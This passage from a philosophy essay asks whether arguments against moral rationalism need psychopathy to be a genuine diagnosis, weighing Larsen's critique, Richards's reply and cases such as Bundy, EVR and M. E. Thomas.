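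In The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?*, the forensic psychologist Henry Richards replies that Larsen glosses over a lot of nuance. He says ethical clinicians give evidence for their scores, and plenty of researchers already believe psychopathy is treatable. He also complains that Larsen has no convincing alternative explanation of why a small number of people commit so many crimes.

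Richards is right that this needs explaining, but the explanation need not be a single disorder. A few patients may take up most of a doctor's time because they are seriously ill, though each has a different illness. Larsen himself says that different researchers can often give the same person the same score, but this doesn't establish that high scorers have one condition either. Two librarians can agree about which books have red covers even if the books have nothing else in common.

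Defenders of the diagnosis have a better reply to Larsen's point about clear cases: doctors recognise many diseases in which few patients have every symptom, so psychopathy could be real even if nobody fits the whole description. Someone who did fit it would also be a poor test of rationalism, because the description includes impulsiveness and a critic of rationalism needs someone who reasons well.

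### Which arguments need psychopathy

Even if Larsen is right and we give up the diagnosis, some arguments against rationalism still work, because they need only one person who is a counterexample to Smith's practicality requirement or to the claim that all fully rational minds converge. That person need not have anything in common with other criminals. The five statements still contradict one another if we rewrite the last three to be about one man.

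But a critic would have to know this man very well, and the people in the literature are disappointing examples. Zavaliy uses Ted Bundy, but Larsen told The Marshall Project that Bundy showed signs of having delusions and hearing voices. EVR's doctors studied him closely, but he could not manage his own morning routine. M. E. Thomas is more promising than either, because she makes sensible plans to deal with her own weaknesses. However, we know what she feels mostly from her own account, and she has never claimed to be free of irrational rages.

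Nichols, Prinz, Kennett and Maibom (2005) need evidence from more than one person, because they want to explain what moral concern depends on. If one callous man plans badly, his callousness and his poor planning may be unrelated. Without the diagnosis of psychopathy, these philosophers would have to argue from separate traits. Researchers could measure callousness, emotional responses and planning in a large group of people, and see which of these traits best predicts moral judgement and conduct. Many already work this way when they study students and other volunteers.

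Evidence that people with weaker emotions make slightly unusual moral judgements would suggest that emotion probably contributes to moral judgement. It would not show that someone without emotions could make no moral judgements, which is Prinz's view, because everyone in the sample would have some emotions. Similarly, if people who sleep an hour less than usual do slightly worse at arithmetic, we can't infer how they would do after a week without sleep.

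Other arguments do not depend on facts about psychopaths. Worsnip's claim that amorality need not be incoherent requires only that we can describe an amoral person whose attitudes fit together. Hume's fictional knave meets that requirement.
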